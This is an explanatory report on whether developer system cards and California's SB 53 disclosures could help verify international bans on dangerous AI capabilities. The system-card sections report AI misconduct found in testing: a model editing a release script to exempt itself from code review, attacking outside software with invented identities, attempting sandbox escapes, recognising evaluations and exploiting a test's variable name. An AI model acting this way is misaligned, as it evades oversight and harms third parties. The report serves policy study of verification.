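# US and Chinese AI disclosure rules as evidence for verifying AI prohibitions

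## What does verifying a ban on some kind of AI require, and what can disclosure contribute?

An AI prohibition is a rule that forbids a kind of AI system, something AI systems do, or something people do with them. Advocates often call the most serious prohibitions red lines. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeared in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly, and its website now lists more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organizations in support. The call asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website.

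An agreement to ban some kind of AI would mainly affect the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers in these two countries build most of the world's most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. If the two governments agreed on a ban, each would want verification, meaning a way to check whether the other was complying without relying on its word. Developers in both countries already disclose information about their models, some of it publicly and some confidentially to a regulator. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the United States, China and the European Union among the places with self-reporting requirements, but adds that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. How much it could still help depends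 first on what the ban forbids.

### Bans on capabilities, behavior and uses

A capability prohibition forbids a model from being able to do something, whether or not anyone asks it to. An example is a ban on models that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A behavior prohibition restricts what a system does when it runs, such as copying itself to another computer without human approval. A use prohibition restricts what people do with AI. For example, a government might promise not to use AI for mass surveillance of public spaces but still own software that could do it.

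Schwab and colleagues sort prohibitions slightly differently, into capability, use and outcome, where an outcome prohibition forbids a specified harmful result regardless of design or intent. Their scheme is useful because it links what a ban targets to the evidence needed to enforce it. A capability ban requires evaluating the model beforehand, a use ban requires policing conduct, and an outcome ban requires incident reports and liability after harm has occurred. Behavior bans probably need some of each, because testers can look for the forbidden behavior in advance, but a system may do something in deployment that no test elicited. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, which exclude the United States and China, prohibitions on what an actor does with a system outnumber prohibitions on what a system can do by nearly four to one.

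The difference between what an AI system can do and what it will do matters to a rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure adversaries that it will not use AI to overpower them. It distinguishes a guarantee that AI systems lack the capabilities for a decisive strategic advantage from a guarantee that they would not use those capabilities even if their operator asked. A promise about behavior is hard to keep even in good faith, because users have repeatedly gotten models to produce what their developers had tried to prevent. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still have the knowledge to answer, and anyone who has its weights (the trained parameters that make up the model) can train it to stop refusing.

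### Declarations and inspections

Arms control shows how disclosure differs from verification. A state first declares what it holds, such as how many missiles it has and at which bases. Inspectors then visit the sites, satellites photograph them, and intelligence agencies look for anything the declaration left out. For nuclear non-proliferation, a third party, the International Atomic Energy Agency, does the checking and reports apparent breaches mainly to the UN Security Council, while the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly. The declaration gives inspectors something specific to check. A missile missing from it is a violation, but without a declaration, finding the missile would not by itself show that the state had broken its promise.

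States have demanded more verification when the stakes were higher and when violations were easier to hide. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes several precedents. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors, because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval buildup. States agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after spending decades working out how to verify it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that covert violations would seriously threaten them. It relies on confidence-building measures, which are not intended to be verifiable, though Harack and colleagues consider them useful where no agreed regime exists.

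American and Chinese companies make their AI disclosures to domestic audiences. An American company that publishes a system card (a document reporting a model's tests, risks and safeguards) writes for customers, critics and officials at home, while a Chinese company that files its chatbot with the authorities writes for those authorities. Neither has to disclose anything to a foreign government, and no foreign inspector checks what they report. Of the four precedents, biological weapons declarations are probably the closest to these disclosures, though states deliberately address those declarations to each other.

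### What verification needs beyond a party's own statements

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the declaration model to AI. It is a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, and it is based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. Organizations would declare the large computing clusters they own and what they use them for. They would also declare model weights, training data, usage data and training code, through technology that lets a checker run agreed tests without taking away confidential information.

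Four things then need checking:

- that the declared training and use of models really happened as described;
- that the declared models, data and code comply with the rule;
- that the declared clusters are not doing other, undeclared work;
- that there are no hidden clusters.

Baker and colleagues think a regime is about as strong as the weakest of these checks, since a violator will try to evade whichever one is least likely to catch them. A published test result helps show whether a declared model complies, but it provides almost no evidence about hidden clusters, which a determined violator would use if everything else were well monitored.

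Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sets of methods, which they call "layers", that could each cover all four points. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Another uses externally attached taps on the data passing between chips, and a third uses external sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. States could start on these personnel-based layers fairly soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal group of conspirators. The chip and device layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until much more research is done. All six are designed for projects using thousands of high-end chips over several months, so they could miss a smaller violation. The proposal treats satellite images and open-source information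 only as less robust supplements, and public disclosures by AI companies would belong in the same category.

Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They distinguish unilateral verification, which a state does without the other's help, from cooperative verification, in which the checked state takes part. Satellites and spies can reveal a rival's overall investment in chips and power, but they cannot reliably show which computations run inside its data centers, and rules about frontier models mostly govern computations. Harack and colleagues therefore turn to cooperative verification. In one version of their scheme, the two sides put narrow-purpose verification hardware into data centers and also build a neutral data center that both can inspect. Agreed tests would run there on the real model without letting either side read the other's data. They judge that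 states could not verify rules on data-center computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verifiability for AI-enabled weapons even then.

A ban poses an extra difficulty because compliance with it is a negative claim. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks one, it must somehow rule out unknown teams and undeclared models. Harack and colleagues describe three ways verifiers cope with this. Verifiers base their work on declared sites and objects, where claims are concrete and limited in number. At the same time, they search for omissions and inconsistencies. They also count something finite, such as computing power, so that each chip accounted for in permitted work leaves less computing power available for forbidden work.

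*Verification methods for international AI agreements* examines ten methods for detecting unauthorized training runs or data centers, grouped by whether they need no access, the suspected country's permission or special rules on hardware. Finding a data center does not show whether a model trained there can design a pathogen. Disclosure might help here, because test reports, incident reports and safety filings concern the model itself. They can give a verifier a specific claim to compare with other evidence, and an employee who knows the claim is false can contradict it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats it as central that other countries can verify compliance rather than take it on trust, but it also allows that weaker measures may be useful when governments combine them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise suggests that an incremental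 approach might begin with self-reporting or tamper-resistant audit trails, since sophisticated verification on chips is years away.

### Three audiences

The public reads what developers and governments publish. A domestic regulator also reads companies' confidential filings and can usually ask for more. A rival state, like the public, has no right to see the regulator's files, but it can compare published claims with what its intelligence agencies collect and what its engineers learn by testing products on open sale. Even a very detailed confidential filing is of no use to the rival state unless the regulator shares it, which it may refuse to do on security grounds, or someone steals it.

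Four bodies appear repeatedly in the US and Chinese arrangements. One of them, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the US Commerce Department and tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives incident reports and confidential risk summaries under SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model that others can build on) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

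The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online services and runs a public registry of algorithms that can influence public opinion. It also runs a separate, stricter filing procedure for generative AI services offered to the public.

TC260 is China's national technical committee on cybersecurity standards. It writes the tests that companies use in those generative AI filings.

### Six tests for usable evidence

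Six tests help to judge whether a disclosure is good evidence: relevance, coverage, precision, checkability, timeliness and the consequences of falsehood. A short disclosure can do better on these tests than a long one.

Relevance means that the information concerns what the ban prohibits. A record showing that a chatbot declines to insult politicians doesn't help verify a ban on models that can help make pathogens. Baker and colleagues point out a less obvious problem. A state might prove that it trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, or that the model scored below a threshold on a risk test, but this would leave open whether either rule addresses the danger that motivated it.

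Coverage is the range of models that the disclosed information describes. A company may describe its public chatbot honestly while running a stronger model only internally or for the army. Baker and colleagues observe that looking at public products would not reveal non-public deployments, such as a large cyberattack operation. Checks that begin at release also start late. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people, all during capability testing. State systems are even harder to cover. Schwab and colleagues excluded defense and national security from their survey because governments often regulate those areas through unpublished instruments, and an outsider cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist.

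A statement is precise if some possible finding would show it to be wrong. "This version scored below 20 percent on this named test in March" meets that standard, while "We take biological risk seriously" is compatible with any finding. Harack and colleagues set aside agreements about intentions for this reason, since nobody can observe an intention. The prohibition itself must also be precise. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* contrasts self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with "power-seeking", which is hard to distinguish from ordinary helpfulness when a system gathers resources for its user's task. However, a researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it matches the abstract risk behind it. A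 more precise disclosure may therefore be less relevant to that risk.

Outsiders may be unable to test even a precise claim. If a developer reports a score on secret questions, run on a model that only its staff can reach, readers have no way to check it. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the test if the developer publishes the model's weights. Access through a website or a programming interface allows a weaker check. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider might recognize a tester from the prompts or the network address and serve doctored answers, though they add that recognizing tests may be difficult.

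A threat to respond to cheating deters only if detection comes soon enough. Nuclear verifiers decide how often to inspect based partly on breakout time, roughly how long a state would need to build a weapon. Frontier AI development tends to take months, so an annual report could reach a rival after the developer had finished a forbidden model.

Cost of falsehood is what the discloser stands to lose if a lie comes out. An inflated claim in a company blog post may embarrass the company somewhat, whereas a false statement in a filing can bring a fine if the law provides for one. But a fine deters only a company that is deceiving its own government, so a rival state also has to worry that the government wanted the violation and could let the lie stand. Baker and colleagues list the problem of deciding whether a company's breach has its government's backing among the broader challenges for verification.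 They tentatively suggest requiring governments to report breaches on their own territory, so that failing to report one could itself count as a sign of complicity.

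## What do American developers' system cards reveal?

American AI developers usually publish a system card when they release a major model. Some cards are book-length. R&D World, a trade magazine, reported that Anthropic published 245 pages on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from general release because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Developers began publishing cards voluntarily, but SB 53 now requires large developers to publish some of the same information.

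Much of the cards' content is irrelevant to a ban. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports scores for medical advice, factual errors and the treatment of teenage users. A verifier would mostly read the passages where a developer judges whether its model has a dangerous capability or reports what the model did when it had a chance to break a rule.

### How a developer reaches a finding

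The process starts with the company's frontier AI framework, which defines the capabilities the company considers dangerous enough to need special safeguards. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI uses two danger levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create a known severe threat.

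A direct test of that would require novices to try to make a weapon. OpenAI hypothesizes that a main obstacle for novices is practical laboratory skill, especially the know-how that written protocols leave out and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. It therefore chose four sets of questions on laboratory work instead, and set a threshold for each based on how human experts performed.

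The company then runs the tests, and here the model's safety training gets in the way, since refusals lower the score. OpenAI deals with this partly by counting every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper bound on what the model knows. For some other tests it uses a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual tendency to refuse. It tests the safeguards separately. These were Astra's results on the four laboratory tests:

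| Test | Expert bar | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

On the tacit knowledge test, Astra fails by its raw score but passes when the score is adjusted for refusals. Its true ability probably lies somewhere between the two. OpenAI used the adjusted scores, counted three of the four tests as above the bar, and, as a precaution, decided to treat Astra as High. It also suspects that two of the four tests are saturated, meaning that models now do too well on them for the scores to be very informative.

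The company's staff and leaders make the final decision using their judgment. They weigh the scores, expert opinion and outside testing without a formula for combining them.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the weapons and research thresholds

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. On its Transparency Hub, where it summarizes its system cards, Anthropic (2026) reports how the model measured against two weapons thresholds. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers help with developing new weapons of these kinds, which takes rare expertise.

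Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities because it is broadly as capable as earlier models that the company had conservatively put in that class. Writing about one of those earlier models, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident that any model passes this threshold. The classification is therefore a precaution, and Anthropic doesn't claim to have shown that a novice with Claude could make a weapon. Under a ban on the capability, a rival could cite the classification as an admission of a violation, and Anthropic could reply that it was only a precaution.

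Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold. The model scored about the same as Mythos 5.1 on the relevant evaluations, so the conclusion depends heavily on experts who probed it for weaknesses. They found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it had relied on abstracts. It also made scientific errors that non-expert users failed to notice. Anthropic still restricts access to the model's help with biology research that could be used for both good and harm. A different panel of experts might have judged the model differently, and outsiders have no score they could check to settle the question.

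A third threshold concerns AI research, and it would matter for a ban on systems that can automate their own improvement. Anthropic says that it has not observed a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress attributable to AI, and that the model is not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. On an internal test of real engineering problems its staff had solved, Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 percent, while Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85 percent. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran its own tests and got results consistent with this.

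The 55.8 percent figure is precise, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether 85 percent is the right threshold. The claim about doubling is even harder to check because only Anthropic has the records of how fast its research moves. To decide how much of any acceleration came from AI, Anthropic must also estimate how fast its staff would have worked without AI.

Anthropic assesses its smaller models partly by comparing them with more capable ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so Anthropic concludes that it doesn't cross the higher thresholds either. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic ran only automated tests for weapons capabilities, without human experts or participants. The inference is reasonable, but a model that is weaker overall can still do better on some tasks. Haiku 5.5 outperformed both Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the part of one biology test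 that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences.

Anthropic also tested whether Opus 5.5 would try to leave a sandbox, which is a computer environment closed off from everything the task doesn't require. Another Claude model invented situations that might lead it to try. Opus 5.5 attempted to cross a boundary in 1.5 percent of cases, and Anthropic rated all of these attempts as low severity. Verifying a ban on escaping human control would require this sort of result. However, Anthropic designed the test and a Claude model carried out the investigation.

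Some of the reasoning behind these findings is in separate Risk Reports. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the company's case on sabotage by its models claim by claim, starting from experience with earlier models and the incentives that training creates. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links to a redacted public version of the August edition.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

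OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and declared it the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

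Several automated tests supported the same conclusion. On SRE-Bench, where a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 99.2 percent of challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from software resembling parts of its internal systems. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets, and Sol broke one.

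The more direct evidence came from experiments in which OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. They gave the model source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to compromise a widely used browser. After 29 hours it succeeded against a version that turned out to lack some of the normal protections. The experts then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate experiment, Astra took less than 12 hours to build a working attack on a hardened operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer.

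OpenAI withholds the names of these products, their detailed configurations and the way the attacks worked, because the flaws may remain unpatched. This is a good reason, and a rival government would probably accept it, but outsiders cannot yet check the central evidence for the Critical finding. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. If they publish fixes and credit the finder, outsiders could later match some of those fixes to the account in the card.

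Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra and got slightly different results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol, and its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular may have used different targets or defined "hardened" differently. Either way, OpenAI classified Astra at the more dangerous level even though Irregular's results gave it some grounds for a lower classification.

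OpenAI found that Astra had not reached the Critical level in biology. A model reaches that level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a person. OpenAI used four prediction tests as proxies. In one, models had to predict how well three little-known bat coronaviruses would enter cells through the receptor proteins of 35 mammals. The test used unpublished laboratory results. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.75, and the best version of Astra scored 0.45. It also fell short of the thresholds on the other three tests.

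Astra's card also shows that the same model can do far more for some users than for others. OpenAI offers vetted security workers an access program called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit (a small demonstration that a flaw is usable) with the standard safeguards, and 92 percent through Daybreak Blue. A foreign engineer testing the public product would see it refuse nearly all this work, and could badly underestimate what the model does for selected customers.

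To test behavior, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and let Astra take the final turn. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, meaning that a reasonable user would not expect the action and would strongly object to it, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, a safeguard allowed software releases only from reviewed code, and Astra edited the release script to exempt itself. These figures help verify compliance with a ban on AI systems that exceed their authority, although OpenAI cautions that its internal traffic differs from customers' use.

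### Shorter cards

Other cards contain less information that a verifier could use. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi contrasted Anthropic's roughly 150 pages on that model with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. He complained that Google often named a test and said it had learned a lot from it, but left out the result. He found several such gaps in Anthropic's card too. Gemini 3 Pro dates from late 2025, so this is weak evidence about what Google publishes now.

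Anthropic and OpenAI publish the fullest system cards, but these also differ in length. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi found OpenAI's card for that model stingy after reading two of Anthropic's. A longer card is not necessarily better evidence, since many of its pages may cover unrelated topics such as medical advice. But if a developer names a test and omits the score, a verifier learns only that the developer considered the danger worth testing for.

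### Who sets the bar and marks the test

Developers write their own thresholds and can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic was free to do this because it had made the pledge to the public and no treaty bound it. A finding that a model is "below the threshold" is useful to a verifier only if the threshold stays the same, so a reader comparing system cards from before and after the rewrite has to check whether the company applied the same threshold in both.

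Tests change faster than policies. For Astra, OpenAI retired the tests it had previously used to judge High cyber capability, because models had saturated them. It also replaced two of its three tests for Critical biology with three new ones. It calls the new thresholds preliminary and based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The replacements were probably improvements. In one of the retired tests, a model had to pick out which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of the model worked out that there was only one right answer because a variable name contained "single_true". But a state that had accepted the old test as its measure of compliance would have to negotiate over the new one.

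Developers also do much of the grading. When OpenAI found that the public grader for one cyber benchmark misjudged the cause of some flaws, it added an AI agent to do the grading and told the benchmark's maintainer. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks, Anthropic used the same model that had taken the test to judge whether each attack had used the intended flaw. An arms control inspectorate would not let the inspected side grade itself this way, though neither practice implies cheating.

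Outside testers reduce the problem somewhat. Besides Irregular, OpenAI gave access to the UK AI Security Institute, to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and to SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. SecureBio received a helpful-only version of Astra, so its results cover what the model can do as well as what it will agree to do. On a test of evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, Astra gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both criteria, although SecureBio's experts doubted that the method was practical.

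These testers work with whatever access and time the developer grants, which for Apollo was three days. Models can also recognize that they are being tested. Apollo cited this and its short testing time as reasons not to treat low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence either way.

### Are the cards marketing?

The companies that write these documents also sell the models, and some of the content is promotional. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduces Astra as the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. Even the Critical finding may attract some buyers, because a model that can break into a browser is also very good at finding the flaws that defenders want to fix.

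Other findings are harder to explain as advertising. OpenAI published the UK AI Security Institute's report that Astra, in simulated cyber exercises, had attacked outside software projects that were not part of its task. Astra wrote malicious code and invented identities to get that code accepted. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol, though Astra did better in most other respects.

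Anthropic has made a similar admission about its models as a whole. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, cited the company's assessment that the closely related Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, the risk that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. In August, Anthropic raised the estimate for its models from very low to low because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made the company less certain. A company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to announce this.

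The cards are more convincing as evidence that a developer has broken a capability ban than as evidence that it has kept one. A developer that admits to a dangerous capability or a bad result is usually speaking against its interest, so a rival can give the admission considerable weight. To show compliance, however, a developer has to claim that its model lacks a capability, and this claim serves its interest. For example, Anthropic would have faced a harder decision about releasing Opus 5.5 if it had found that the model crossed the CB-2 threshold.

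### How the cards do on the six tests

The cards are strongest on relevance. Anthropic and OpenAI both test for help with biological weapons, for automated AI research and for cyberattacks, all of which governments might want to ban or limit. The cards also cover model behavior, though in a narrower range of situations. They provide little evidence about compliance with prohibitions on use, because developers write most of each card before customers have had the model for long.

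The cards' coverage of models is much weaker. A company normally publishes a card because it is releasing something, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one. Mythos Preview is an exception. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 together, so readers can at least see that one model exists in two versions with different safeguards. OpenAI describes the controls it placed on Astra inside the company, but it published that account after the internal use had begun.

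The system cards give exact test scores, and many of the cutoffs for those scores are exact too. The capability thresholds that the cutoffs represent are vaguer, since reasonable people can disagree about when help becomes "significant" or how many systems count as "many". A precautionary classification is especially imprecise, because Anthropic could later conclude that a novice had never been able to use Opus 5.5 to make a weapon, and its earlier decision would still not have been false.

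Publishing test questions lets outsiders check a result, but it can also inflate the scores of models trained on those questions. OpenAI and its partners never published their 60 questions on tacit knowledge, which keeps the answers out of training data but prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspects that the result is inflated. When Astra could not exploit one flaw it was given, it used a different one that it remembered from training. Even when the questions are public, outsiders can usually test only the version of a model with safeguards, which will refuse to answer many of them.

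Readers can still compare cards with one another. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* did this without testing any models. The Norwegian research center compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting was. A rival's analysts could do the same and look for tests missing from later cards or previously reported scores that change.

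The cards are frequent. Anthropic published five between late July and early October 2026. OpenAI also gave a warning before it released Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. Before launch, OpenAI also announced that only a group of testers would initially get the most advanced cyber functions. Four weeks' notice of a release is fast by the standards of arms control declarations. Under a ban on building such a model, however, that notice would have come too late, because the model already existed.

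The consequences of a falsehood for a developer are hard to estimate. On September 22 OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores after finding that it had misconfigured the tests, and recorded the change in a public log. Mistakes of this kind seem to do a developer very little harm, and an outsider could not easily tell one from a deliberate error in a more dangerous category. A lie would be riskier where someone else had seen the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, part of a foreign government, ran its own tests on Astra and could have contradicted OpenAI if the company had misreported those results.

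## What does California's SB 53 make public, and what does it keep confidential?

California's legislature gave its reasons for SB 53 in the act, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces in full. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but that some developers did not report enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

SB 53 followed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed before convening experts to propose a policy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the experts proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies would check their claims.

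SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, included third-party audits, but he left them out of SB 53 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Lobbying by the tech industry weakened the law, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

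### Which developers and models the law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties relevant to a verifier apply only to large developers.

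Only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. On Mondaq's reading, SB 53 applies to any developer whose models people in California can use, so it could cover Chinese companies. California would probably struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American offices or assets.

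The threshold is precise, but outsiders cannot easily apply it because developers don't have to publish how much computing power they used. If a foreign analyst finds no SB 53 report for a new model, the developer may have broken the law or stayed just under the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and consider whether people other than the developer can tell which models the law covers.

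The act also leaves out much of what a rival state would most want to know. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the Pentagon hired a developer to build a model for cyberattacks, the developer might not have to disclose anything about the risks of that work, even confidentially.

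### What everyone can read

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework has to cover ten topics, including:

- how the developer sets and applies thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- how it uses outside evaluators;
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft;
- how it manages the risks of using its own models internally.

The act lets each developer decide what its policy says, so two companies can set very different thresholds for help with biological weapons and both comply.

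Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This partly addresses the problem that developers can move their own thresholds. A rival state would have no say in the change, but its analysts would learn of it fairly soon and could judge the justification.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Smaller developers need to include only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework.

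A system card that contains this information satisfies the duty. However, the act requires only summaries, and developers don't have to name their tests or publish their scores. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably cut most of the detail from their cards and still comply, so the information that makes the cards useful to a verifier is mostly voluntary.

A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. Johnson (2025), a reporter at CalMatters, describes hopes that this law will add to what SB 53 makes public. The disclosures might help a verifier slightly, for example if a developer disclosed that it had trained a model on virology data.

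From January 1, 2027, OES must also produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. It must aggregate the information and remove names, so the public will not learn which models were involved, as Johnson points out. The attorney general will produce a similar report on whistleblowers, and both reports go to the legislature and the governor. They could show that deceptive behavior by AI models is becoming more common, but not whether a particular company has broken a ban.

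Developers can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act doesn't require them to show that text to anyone. If a later treaty allowed inspectors to check past claims, they could usefully start with these originals.

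### What only officials receive

The public learns how a large developer intends to manage the risks of using its models internally, but only OES receives summaries of any assessments the developer makes of catastrophic risk from that use. Large developers must send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to OES.

These summaries may be the most valuable documents the law produces for a verifier, because they can cover models that a company never releases and that may have no system card. But the act does not prescribe a format or a set of tests, and it requires OES to limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

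Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to OES. The reporting form must have fields for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use.

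OES or the attorney general may share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies, after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. The provision doesn't mention sharing the summaries about internal use, or sharing anything with foreign governments. All three kinds of document are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so neither a journalist nor an embassy could obtain them through a public records request.

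The act protects whistleblowers whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a serious danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programs as one of six sets of verification methods, but the act doesn't protect an employee who takes the same evidence to a foreign government or an international inspectorate.

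### What counts as a critical safety incident

Developers have to report only events that fit one of four definitions:

- **Stolen or altered weights.** This covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. If foreign spies copied the weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition.
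- **Catastrophic harm.** The act describes this as "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.
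- **Loss of control.** This means "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". One injury is enough, but a model that copied itself to an outside server without hurting anyone would not qualify. The act doesn't define loss of control.
- **Deception of the developer.** No one has to be hurt in this case. The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, and do so in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behavior during an evaluation designed to elicit such deception doesn't count.

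The deception category is the most relevant to a ban on AI systems that escape human control, because it covers a warning sign as well as the harm. But the developer's own staff must notice the deception, decide that no test was meant to provoke it, and judge that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A model that broke into another company's systems without deceiving its own developer might not fall into this category.

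The act's whistleblower provisions define weight theft more broadly, including cases that cause only property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects but doesn't require the company to report anything.

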